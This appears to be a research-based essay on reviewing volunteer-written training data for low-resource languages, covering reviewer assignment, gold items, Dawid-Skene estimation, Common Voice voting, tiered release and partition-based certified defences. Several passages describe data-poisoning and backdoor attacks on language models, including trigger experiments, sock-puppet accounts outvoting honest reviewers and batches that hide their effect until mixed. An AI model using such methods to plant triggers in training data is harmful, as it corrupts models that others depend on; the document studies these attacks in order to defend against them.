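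Such a test needs native speakers who agree with one another, and they may not. In *SSA-COMET*, the two evaluators' scores had a correlation of 0.757 for Twi but 0.249 for Zulu, although the evaluators had trained for the task and passed a test. The Zulu translations were generally better, which may have lowered the correlation by leaving less variation in quality. Low agreement between a judge and one Zulu speaker would therefore be hard to interpret.

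An accurate judge could still approve a subtly poisoned entry if it checks that entry alone. A project could give the judge all of one contributor's entries and have it look for recurring oddities. None of these studies tested this, but it would take little effort to try.

### Letting models write and people verify

Some projects avoid collecting answers from volunteers. For InstructLR, Keita and colleagues had one model write instructions in French on 20 topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro then translated each instruction into Zarma and wrote an answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash checked the drafts using 3,000 clean Zarma sentences, 20 grammar rules and bilingual glossaries. Native speakers read only the drafts it flagged or corrected.

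Speakers therefore reviewed about 14% of the 50,000 drafts, and the rest entered the dataset unread. The checker also raised many false alarms. Speakers found that 78% of the 2,535 drafts it had corrected had needed no correction. Keita and colleagues estimate that automated filtering cut costs by 88%. They acknowledge that both the checker and the speakers focused on grammar and fluency, so Gemini's factual mistakes could remain.

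They repeated the process for Bambara and Fulfulde and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the results. Native speakers preferred its answers to those of a model trained on machine-translated data in 78% to 84% of comparisons. But they rated its correctness at only 2.9 out of 5 in Zarma, compared with 4.0 in Bambara and 3.8 in Fulfulde. The data may therefore be much better than machine translation but still unreliable.

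*Multi-SFT* (Baiamonte, Zeinalipour and colleagues, 2026) used models to translate or write 502,818 pairs in English, German, Spanish, French and Italian. For most of the datasets, two people independently graded 50 or 60 entries per language. They rated between 72% and 100% of the entries positively, depending on the dataset and language. The samples totaled about 2,040 entries, or 0.4% of the collection. The team also reviewed all 5,414 entries in three small safety datasets.

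The lowest figure, 72%, was for Italian instructions with explicit constraints, such as a required format. With a sample of 50, the true share of faulty entries could plausibly be between 17% and 42%, or 2,500 to 6,300 of the 15,000 entries. Some faulty entries broke the constraints and others left out necessary context. Models write these languages well and linguists are easy to find for them, so the results are weak evidence about Zarma.

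Human correction doesn't always help either. *Evaluating Native-Speaker Preferences on Machine Translation and Post-Edits for Five African Languages* (2026) reports that, in three of the five languages, native speakers mostly preferred the raw machine translation to a human-edited version. The editors weren't necessarily wrong, since an edit can make a sentence more accurate but less fluent. Still, the result suggests that projects should have someone check the corrections too.

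Having models write the answers closes the easiest route for poisoning, because strangers can no longer submit their own. Sock-puppet accounts and leaderboards also stop mattering. But much of Multi-SFT is translated from existing public datasets, and translation would spread any poisoned examples in them to several languages.

The approach also makes a project depend on a few models. If Gemini is wrong about farming in Niger, it may repeat the error in hundreds of Zarma answers, and a checker from the same model family may share the error. A backdoored model could poison the whole dataset. Volunteers' mistakes are more varied, and each one usually affects a smaller share of the entries.

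### Why a batch can look harmless on its own

A model fine-tuned only on a suspect contributor's entries may not show a backdoor that the same entries would create as part of a larger dataset. In one experiment, Clarke and colleagues kept the training set at 30,000 number lists and varied how many were poisoned. When the prompt contained the trigger, the model answered in German 58.7% of the time if 30% of the lists were poisoned, but never if all of them were.

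An organiser can't approve a batch once and for all. A set of poisoned recipes might have no visible effect in March but produce a working backdoor in June, after honest volunteers have contributed hundreds of ordinary recipes. Developers may also add recipes from elsewhere after the project has finished its tests.

Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify where data came from, such as a distinctive template, before mixing sources, but they have not tested this. Removing such features would be difficult with volunteers' writing, where the trigger could be any name or topic.

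The better test compares a model trained on the full dataset with one trained without the suspect's entries, and in a small language it can cover every contributor. Five contributors require six training runs, which is practical with a small model. The organisers would then ask all six models the same questions and look for answers that change when one person's entries are missing. But if none of the questions contains the trigger, the models may give much the same answers. Taking the questions from the suspect's own prompts makes the test more likely to work, because the trigger must appear somewhere in those prompts.

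## Review designs for languages with few readers

Automated checks can reduce the number of entries that people need to review, but a project with only a few reviewers still has to decide who reviews which entries and what to do with the ones nobody reviews. Some review designs are meant to keep bad entries out, and others make it easier to trace and remove the ones that get in.

### Caps on one contributor's share

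A platform can cap each person's contributions without anyone having to read them. It counts each contributor's entries and sets aside any above a limit, which can be a number or a share of the language's released data. If the limit is a share s of the release and everyone else has written R entries, one contributor can have at most sR/(1 − s) entries in it. With a 40% cap and 800 entries by other people, the limit is 533 entries, so the platform would set aside 667 from someone who wrote 1,200.

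Capping how much each volunteer can contribute can exclude a lot of data because volunteers contribute very unequal amounts. In Common Voice, a Mozilla project, volunteers record themselves reading sentences aloud and check one another's recordings. *From Scarcity to Scale* (Jahani, Dawodi and Baktash, 2026) reports a Gini coefficient of 0.941 for the 6,654 contributors to its Pashto data. The coefficient is 0 if everyone contributes equally and close to 1 if one person does nearly everything. Common Voice applies a gentler limit by advising volunteers who have recorded about 300 clips to recruit new speakers and check recordings instead.

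A limit of 300 entries per contributor would have stopped the Aya contributor with 3,684 malformed entries early on. It would not stop an attacker, since 50 to 90 poisoned entries were enough in the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiments and an attacker can get around any cap by opening a second account. In a language with one contributor, a cap on each person's share of the entries would block everything. A limit is probably more useful as a pause, where the platform accepts a newcomer's first 50 entries and then takes no more until someone has read a few of them.

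### Random assignment of reviewers

If reviewers choose which entries to review, they can skip the long ones, and friends can approve each other's work. With random assignment, the software picks a reviewer from everyone who reads the language except the author, hides the author's name, and passes the entry to someone else if the reviewer misses a deadline.

*Machine Translation for Nko* (Doumbouya, Diané and colleagues, 2023) describes software that automatically assigns translation and review work. Nko is a written standard for several closely related West African languages. One person translates a sentence and two others copyedit it in turn. If either copyeditor changes anything, a fourth person checks the result. The software never gives anyone the same sentence twice.

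The team had only three translators, too few to finish this process, so the organisers created extra accounts for the two most experienced ones. That was reasonable in a team whose members all knew each other, but anyone counting accounts in the logs would overestimate how many people had checked a sentence.

Repeated copyediting also took a lot of work, with 22,426 checks on 8,202 sentences, or about 2.7 per sentence. In the largest set, copyeditors changed 48% of the sentences in the first round and 35% in each of the next two. Some of those changes were surely matters of taste, but the rates in the later rounds suggest that a single reading misses many problems.

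Assigning reviewers at random only makes a difference if a language has at least two eligible reviewers besides the author. It takes little effort where those people exist, but it can't help much once one person controls most of the accounts.

### An independent reading before release

A stricter rule is to hold back every entry until someone other than its author approves it. This needs only one more reader, but checking 2,000 entries takes about 100 hours, as calculated earlier.

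Small languages can sometimes have a second speaker check contributions. For *Oral to Web* (2026), which recorded languages of Bangladesh, a different speaker from the same community checked the recordings. The fieldwork involved 77 speakers and 43 validators, with a median of four speakers per language. Researchers visited these communities, though, which most online projects can't do. *Crowdsourcing Piedmontese to Test LLMs on Non-Standard Orthography* (2026) reports that only 102 translated sentences had at least one human review. Most of its volunteers were in their twenties, and the project failed to reach the older people who are more likely to know the language.

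A project can also have a reviewer for every language and still leave some translations without independent review. *Ibom NLP* (2025) used three linguists for each of several Nigerian languages. Each linguist translated one of three sets of text, and one of them, the lead translator, also reviewed the translations. Under the process described, the lead's own set, about a third of the data, had no independent reviewer.

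Requiring two approvals is stricter still. *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* (2026) describes an audit of Korean speech tests in which two people judged each item separately, and an item passed only if both approved. In one of the tests, 92.1% of 178 items passed the check for whether a listener could determine the answer. This is a cautious estimate because every disagreement counts as a fault, but having both reviewers check every entry halves the number they can cover.

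Professional review doesn't guarantee clean data either. *No Language Left Behind* (2022) describes separate teams of vetted translators and reviewers for FLORES-200, a translation test set in more than 200 languages. *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages* (2024) reports that reviewers of FLORES-200's predecessor scored a 20% sample and accepted a language if it scored at least 90 out of 100. For *Correcting the Tamazight Portions of FLORES+ and OLDI Seed Datasets*, Oktem, Farhi and colleagues later had linguists check the Tamazight text in the current version of FLORES. The linguists corrected 36% of the sentences, changing an average of 19% of the tokens in those sentences. Some problems were mistranslations, but others were inconsistent spelling and too many loanwords, on which competent speakers may disagree.

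### Gold items

Organisers can estimate what share of faults a reviewer notices by mixing in gold items, whose correct judgement they already know, and removing them before release. If a reviewer flags 16 of 20 faulty gold items, the estimated detection rate is 80%, but with so few items the true rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. Adding 20 good items to measure false alarms brings the reading time to two hours.

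The method works with a single reviewer, which makes it useful in a small language. An organiser who can't read the language can still prepare items that check whether the reviewer is paying attention, by swapping the answers to two unrelated questions or changing a year written in digits. To test whether the reviewer notices bad grammar, the organiser needs a second speaker to write the items, but only once.

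Gold items measure a reviewer's ability but not their honesty, because a dishonest reviewer can judge them correctly and still approve an accomplice's entries. The results also apply only to faults like the ones tested.

### Estimating reliability from agreement

With enough reviewers, organisers can estimate how reliable each reviewer is without knowing any correct answers. The standard method is the Dawid-Skene model, which the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979. It assumes that each entry is either good or faulty, and that reviewers make mistakes independently. Reviewer j has probability hⱼ of flagging a faulty entry and probability aⱼ of flagging a good one. The share of faulty entries is π.

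The calculation starts with a rough guess for each entry, such as the share of reviewers who flagged it, and then alternates between two steps.

**Step 1: estimate the reviewers.** Let pᵢ be the current chance that entry i is faulty, and let vᵢⱼ be 1 if reviewer j flagged it and 0 otherwise. Then π is the average of all the pᵢ, and

hⱼ = Σᵢ pᵢvᵢⱼ / Σᵢ pᵢ

aⱼ = Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ)vᵢⱼ / Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ)

**Step 2: estimate the entries.** Let Bᵢ be the probability of the votes on entry i if it is faulty, found by multiplying hⱼ for each reviewer who flagged it and 1 − hⱼ for each who didn't. Gᵢ is the same product with aⱼ, for a good entry. Then

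pᵢ = πBᵢ / [πBᵢ + (1 − π)Gᵢ]

The two steps repeat until the numbers barely change. Suppose reviewers A, B and C each judge the same ten entries. A and B always agree, while C often differs from them. In the first pass, step 1 gives A and B each a detection rate of 0.83 and a false-alarm rate of 0.11, and gives C rates of 0.67 and 0.22. Step 2 then gives the last column of the table.

| Votes | Entries | Chance faulty at the start | Chance faulty after one round |
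|---|---|---|---|
| All three flag it | 2 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Only A and B flag it | 2 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Only C flags it | 2 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Nobody flags it | 4 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The model now rates A and B as more reliable than C. Another pass widens the gap, raising the estimated detection rate to 0.96 for A and B and lowering it to 0.52 for C.

Now suppose A and B are two accounts run by one person, who wrote the two poisoned entries that only C flagged. The votes are the same, so the model still rates the poisoned entries as almost certainly good and C, the only honest reviewer, as unreliable. More rounds increase the probability it assigns to this wrong answer.

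The model also fails with one honest reader, because the share of entries that reader flags can't determine three unknowns: the share that are faulty, how often the reader flags faulty entries, and how often the reader flags sound ones. If the reader flags 10% of entries, it could be that 10% are faulty and the reader is perfect, that 50% are faulty and the reader notices a fifth of them, or that none are faulty and the reader is too strict. Two readers produce three independent numbers (how often both flag an entry, only the first does, and only the second does), but the model then has five unknowns. With three readers there are seven of each, so the model needs at least three readers, and all three need to judge many of the same entries.

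A small project can still measure how closely its volunteers agree. Keita and colleagues did this on 351 Zarma samples and got 0.793, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This suggests that the volunteers applied similar standards, but two people can also agree because they both missed the same fault.

### Votes in Common Voice

Common Voice has the best documented voting system of these projects. A reviewer listens to a recording and votes on whether it matches the written sentence. *How clips validation works?*, a discussion on the project's forum, calls this a "2 out of 3 rule". Two positive votes accept a clip and two negative votes reject it. If the first two reviewers disagree, a third decides. Ties can still occur because several people may vote at the same moment. According to *How does validating/ voting work, exactly?*, the release software treats a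 tie with three or more votes as a rejection, although the platform may keep showing the clip to reviewers.

Accounts of the rule differ on whether a vote of two to one is enough. Hernández Mena, Scalvini and í Lág (2025) write in *Automatic Validation of the Non-Validated Spanish Speech Data of Common Voice 17.0* that a clip needs at least two more positive votes than negative ones, so two to one would fall short. Common Voice publishes the vote counts, so a developer can check what happened to a particular clip, but Aya's release doesn't allow this kind of check.

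The table shows how much audio had passed review. The figures come from Jahani and colleagues and from Mozilla Common Voice's own data sheets: *Common Voice Scripted Speech 24.0* (2025) for Votic, a nearly extinct language of north-western Russia, and *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026) for English.

| Language | Hours recorded | Speakers | Hours validated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persian | 429 | 4,639 | 87% |
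| English | 3,766 | 99,724 | 73% |
| Pashto | 2,769 | 6,654 | 35% |
| Urdu | 302 | 498 | 27% |
| Votic | 0.28 | 6 | 21% |

A shortage of speakers can't fully explain review backlogs. Hernández Mena and colleagues report that in an earlier version of Common Voice, 75% of the 2,220 hours of Spanish had not passed review. People seem to prefer recording to checking, and the backlog grows when a project grows quickly. Rahman and ur Rehman (2026), in *Pashto Common Voice*, found that by September 2025, 56.0% of the Pashto clips had passed review, 4.8% had failed and 39.2% were awaiting review. By December the collection had grown from 147 to 2,769 hours, and about 1.57 million clips were awaiting review.

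Voting on instruction data would be slower than voting on speech clips. A clip lasts about four or five seconds and the reviewer has the correct text on screen, while checking an instruction pair may take several minutes and require looking up facts. Hernández Mena and colleagues cleared part of the Spanish backlog by accepting clips whose automatic transcript matched the sentence. Open-ended answers have no reference text, so they can't be checked this way.

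### Language leads and contribution rules

For BabyBabelLM, the collection of child-oriented text, Jumelet and colleagues gave most languages a single lead researcher who was "fluent in or familiar with" the language. The leads chose sources, checked that the material suited the project, and consulted local experts. One person can cover a language because most of the text comes from existing collections, and judging a published set of children's books takes less time than judging thousands of separate entries. But 16 of the 45 languages relied entirely on general multilingual collections. The project reviews outside additions against its guidelines. It sorts languages into tiers by dataset size, so a language's tier doesn't show how well anyone checked its text.

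The Open Language Data Initiative (OLDI) relies more on documentation. In its *Contribution Guidelines*, OLDI asks people to contact the organisers before starting and to submit a dataset card describing the translation and quality checks. Contributors must also sign off with their real name to confirm that they have the legal right to share the work. WMT's 2026 rules call for qualified native speakers "wherever possible" and strongly encourage, but don't require, a check by at least one more native speaker. They prohibit raw machine translation. The paper accompanying a submission should state how many translators took part and whether anyone independent reviewed any of the data.

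These rules allow very different amounts of review. *Findings of the WMT 2025 Shared Task* (Dale, Burchell and colleagues, 2025) describes one accepted test set, in Southern Uzbek, that a single native linguist translated. For another, in six varieties of Romansh, two expert linguists reviewed the work of professional translators. OLDI also accepts corrections to published data. One team revised two-thirds of the sentences in Norwegian Bokmål, a language with millions of readers, so errors can evidently last a long time even when many people could find them.

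### Readers of closely related languages

If a project can't find a second reader, someone who reads a closely related language may help. The Nko translators, who are also fluent in Bambara, noticed faults in a Bambara dataset they were using as a reference. Some entries did not match their English originals, some were entirely in French, and none had the tone marks that distinguish many words.

Those translators knew Bambara itself, so they are a favourable example. A Xhosa reader could probably tell whether a Zulu answer addresses its question, but might mistake correct Zulu for a spelling error. Even people who speak a language of the same name may not understand each other. Mehta and colleagues cite a survey that found seven mutually unintelligible dialects of Gondi. A project should record reviews by readers of a related language separately, as content checks, and leave them out of its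 reviewer coverage.

### Identifiers, tiers and training weights

Some bad entries will get through any of these checks, so a project also needs ways to contain them after release. The easiest is to keep a contributor identifier with every entry, as Aya does, so that anyone who finds a suspicious entry can look up the contributor's other entries. The identifier can be a random-looking code, as in Common Voice, whose terms forbid users from trying to identify speakers.

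A project can also publish its data in tiers by review status. One file might hold entries that independent readers approved, and another might hold entries nobody has read. Common Voice does this with separate files for validated, rejected and undecided clips. Tiers require no extra review, but they work only if developers respect them, and a developer who wants as much Sindhi as possible may combine the files.

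Developers can limit a contributor's influence without deleting anything by giving their entries less weight in training. One way is to multiply each entry's loss by

w = min(1, K/n)

where n is the number of entries that contributor wrote and K is a limit. With K = 200, each entry by someone who wrote 1,200 counts one-sixth as much, while people with 200 or fewer are unaffected. This protects a model from one prolific person's habits and repeated mistakes. It does little about someone who submits 50 poisoned entries, because those keep their full weight.

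### Removal and retraining

If a project decides a contributor is untrustworthy, it can remove everything submitted under that contributor's identifier. A developer should then go back to the model as it was before fine-tuning and fine-tune it again without those entries, since further training on clean data doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. For a small model and a few thousand entries, this takes one short training run. A company with a large model may wait until its next version to retrain.

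Removing an untrustworthy person's work is harder when they have edited other people's entries. If they edited 300 such entries, deleting all 300 would also discard the original authors' work. The Nko software saves every version of a sentence, so a project with similar records could restore the earlier text. Translations and copies in other collections are harder to trace because their makers may have dropped the identifiers. If a language has only one contributor, removing that person's entries deletes all of the language's data.

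### Training on partitions and taking a vote

None of these measures guarantees that a model will be unaffected by a few unnoticed entries. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) provides such a guarantee for image classifiers. The method assigns each training example to one of several separate partitions, using a fixed rule that depends only on the example itself. It then trains one model on each partition, and the models vote on every new image.

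An added or deleted example affects only one partition, so it can change at most one vote. The worst it can do is move a vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the winner has V₁ votes and the runner-up V₂, the result is certain to survive r such changes whenever

V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2r + 1

Suppose 50 models vote on an answer, with 30 choosing "Salvador", 15 choosing "Recife" and five choosing "Natal". The gap is 15, so r is 7, meaning that no seven poisoned entries could have changed the result, whatever they contained and however well they were hidden. Eight might have, by switching eight votes from Salvador to Recife, which would then win 23 to 22. The guarantee doesn't cover whether the winning answer is true, so it doesn't help if most of the honest data is wrong.

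Levine and Feizi could guarantee the result for at least half of the test images against more than 500 added or deleted examples on handwritten digits, 20 on traffic signs and nine on a harder set of small photographs. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that such methods also cover backdoors, provided the trigger wouldn't work on a model trained without poison.

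The method is much harder to use with language models. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, point out that a change to one token can alter every token after it. Models may also split the vote by wording the same correct answer differently. Ghitu and Wicker therefore ask the narrower question of how many poisoned entries it would take to produce a particular harmful word or phrase. In the example, changing the winner takes at least eight poisoned entries, but making Natal win takes at least 13 because it starts with only five votes.

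In tests, partitioning and voting cut the success rate of backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%. The extra computing is needed mainly when people use the system. Training 50 models on a fiftieth of the data each need not take much more computing than training one model on all of it, but all 50 must then vote on each token, so a 300-token answer requires 15,000 predictions instead of 300. Ghitu and Wicker reduced the delay by fine-tuning only part of each model, but this also weakened the guarantee.

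In small languages, each model may also get very few entries. To withstand 50 poisoned entries, the gap must be at least 101 votes, which requires at least 101 models. A project with 2,000 entries could then give each model only about 20.

A project could instead put all of one contributor's entries in the same partition. The vote could then withstand a limited number of bad accounts, rather than a limited number of bad entries. Three contributors are enough to withstand one bad account if all three models agree. But each model would learn from only one person, and someone with three accounts could control the vote. If a language had a single contributor, only one model would have seen any entries in it.

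### Two readers, twenty hours and 2,000 entries

Suppose four people have written 2,000 entries in a language, and two other speakers, who don't work closely with the authors or each other, can each spend ten hours checking them. At three minutes per entry, including time to look up a fact, each reviewer can check 200 entries. They can't read everything, so the plan has to produce a small set of approved entries and a useful estimate of the quality of the rest.

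Before they start, the organiser runs the automatic checks and corrects any obvious language labels. Each reader then divides their time as follows:

1. **Hour 1:** judge 20 gold items, ten of them faulty.
2. **Hours 2 to 9:** judge 160 entries, 40 from each contributor, chosen at random and grouped by contributor. Ten of each group go to both readers, and the other 30 go to one reader only.
3. **Hour 10:** compare notes, settle disagreements and decide what to do about each contributor.

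Together, the two reviewers read 70 different entries from each contributor, or 280 in total, which gives a reviewer coverage of 14%. If both read the same entries, they would cover only 160. Equal samples make sense because a contributor's fault rate is about as hard to estimate whether the contributor submitted 500 entries or 1,200. The ten entries per contributor that both reviewers read show whether they apply the same standard, but are too few for anything more.

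The table shows one possible outcome.

| Contributor | Entries | Read | Rejected | Not read | What happens to the unread entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,200 | 70 | 2 | 1,130 | Release as unread |
| B | 500 | 70 | 21 | 430 | Hold for repair |
| C | 200 | 70 | 1 | 130 | Release as unread |
| D | 100 | 70 | 0 | 30 | Release as unread |

The project would publish the 256 approved entries as its recommended file. Each entry would list its contributor's identifier, the reader's identifier, the number of readings and the votes. No contributor would supply more than 28% of the file, so the equal samples also limit each contributor's share.

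A second file holds the 1,290 unread entries from A, C and D. Each entry should have a label with its contributor's sample result, such as "70 read, 2 rejected", and a note that nobody independent has read the entry. Developers who use this file may want to give A's entries less weight, since A wrote 88% of them. The remaining 454 entries, 24 that the readers rejected and 430 unread ones from B, stay out of the release. If the faults in B's entries share a cause, such as missing instructions, B may be able to fix them all in a few hours.

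The label on A's entries matters because two rejections out of 70 is weak evidence of the true fault rate. That rate could plausibly be between 0.3% and 10%, so more than 100 of the unread entries might be bad.

Comparing notes helps readers catch subtle patterns. Suppose 50 of A's entries are the recipes that end with the weather, and a reader might notice the pattern only at the third one. Each reader alone has a 23% chance of seeing three. If both write down every odd ending and pool their notes in the last hour, the chance that they have seen three between them is 57%. They should judge the entries separately first, or one reader's opinion will influence the other's.

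The plan depends most on reading speed. At six minutes per entry, the readers would cover about 140 entries instead of 280. At one minute, they could cover about 840, but with little time to look anything up, and the gold items might show that they were missing more problems.

### Whether these rules shut people out

The most serious objection to release thresholds and identity checks is that they fall hardest on the communities that volunteer projects exist to serve. A rule requiring two approvals barely affects English but leaves about four minutes of usable audio in Votic. Identity checks can exclude people who lack official documents, and they may endanger minority-language speakers whose government is hostile to their language. Even a real-name rule such as OLDI's could put some people off. By contrast, Mozilla Foundation describes changes to Common Voice that let small communities start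 collecting data with less preparatory work.

Tiered release addresses much of the complaint about thresholds because it discards nobody's work. A community with one active writer can still publish everything, provided it labels the work as unreviewed. Some contributors may find that label insulting, but the organisers can explain that it reflects the project's shortage of reviewers.

Paying reviewers deals with the shortage itself. At Aya's annotator rate of 30 Canadian dollars an hour, the 20 hours in the worked case would cost $600, and reading the 1,720 remaining entries once would cost $2,580. A funded project could afford this, but many volunteer groups could not. Reviewers should get an hourly wage or a salary, since Mehta and colleagues found that paying translators per sentence rewarded haste. They also found that including the work in the regular duties of a partner organisation's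 staff was effective.

Recruitment may help more than either, because a language with one reader on a platform may have many more who have never heard of the platform. The number of speakers who had recorded Pashto for Common Voice rose from nine in March 2024 to 971 three months later, after a volunteer organiser arranged coverage by Voice of America's Pashto service. Rahman and ur Rehman credit the broadcasts, although they had no comparison group. Sindhi, which had one active contributor in Aya, is among the fastest-growing languages in version 26.0 of Common Voice, according to Mozilla Common Voice's *Release live*.

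Vouching can replace identity documents. Two known speakers confirm that a newcomer is a real person who speaks the language and has no other account, and the project stores only that confirmation. This protects people's privacy and makes sock-puppet accounts harder to create. One careless member could still admit several fake accounts, but limiting how many people each member can vouch for would reduce that risk. The first members could also keep out rivals or speakers of another dialect, so newcomers need another way in, such as a short video call with an organiser, and permission to contribute to the unread tier while they wait.
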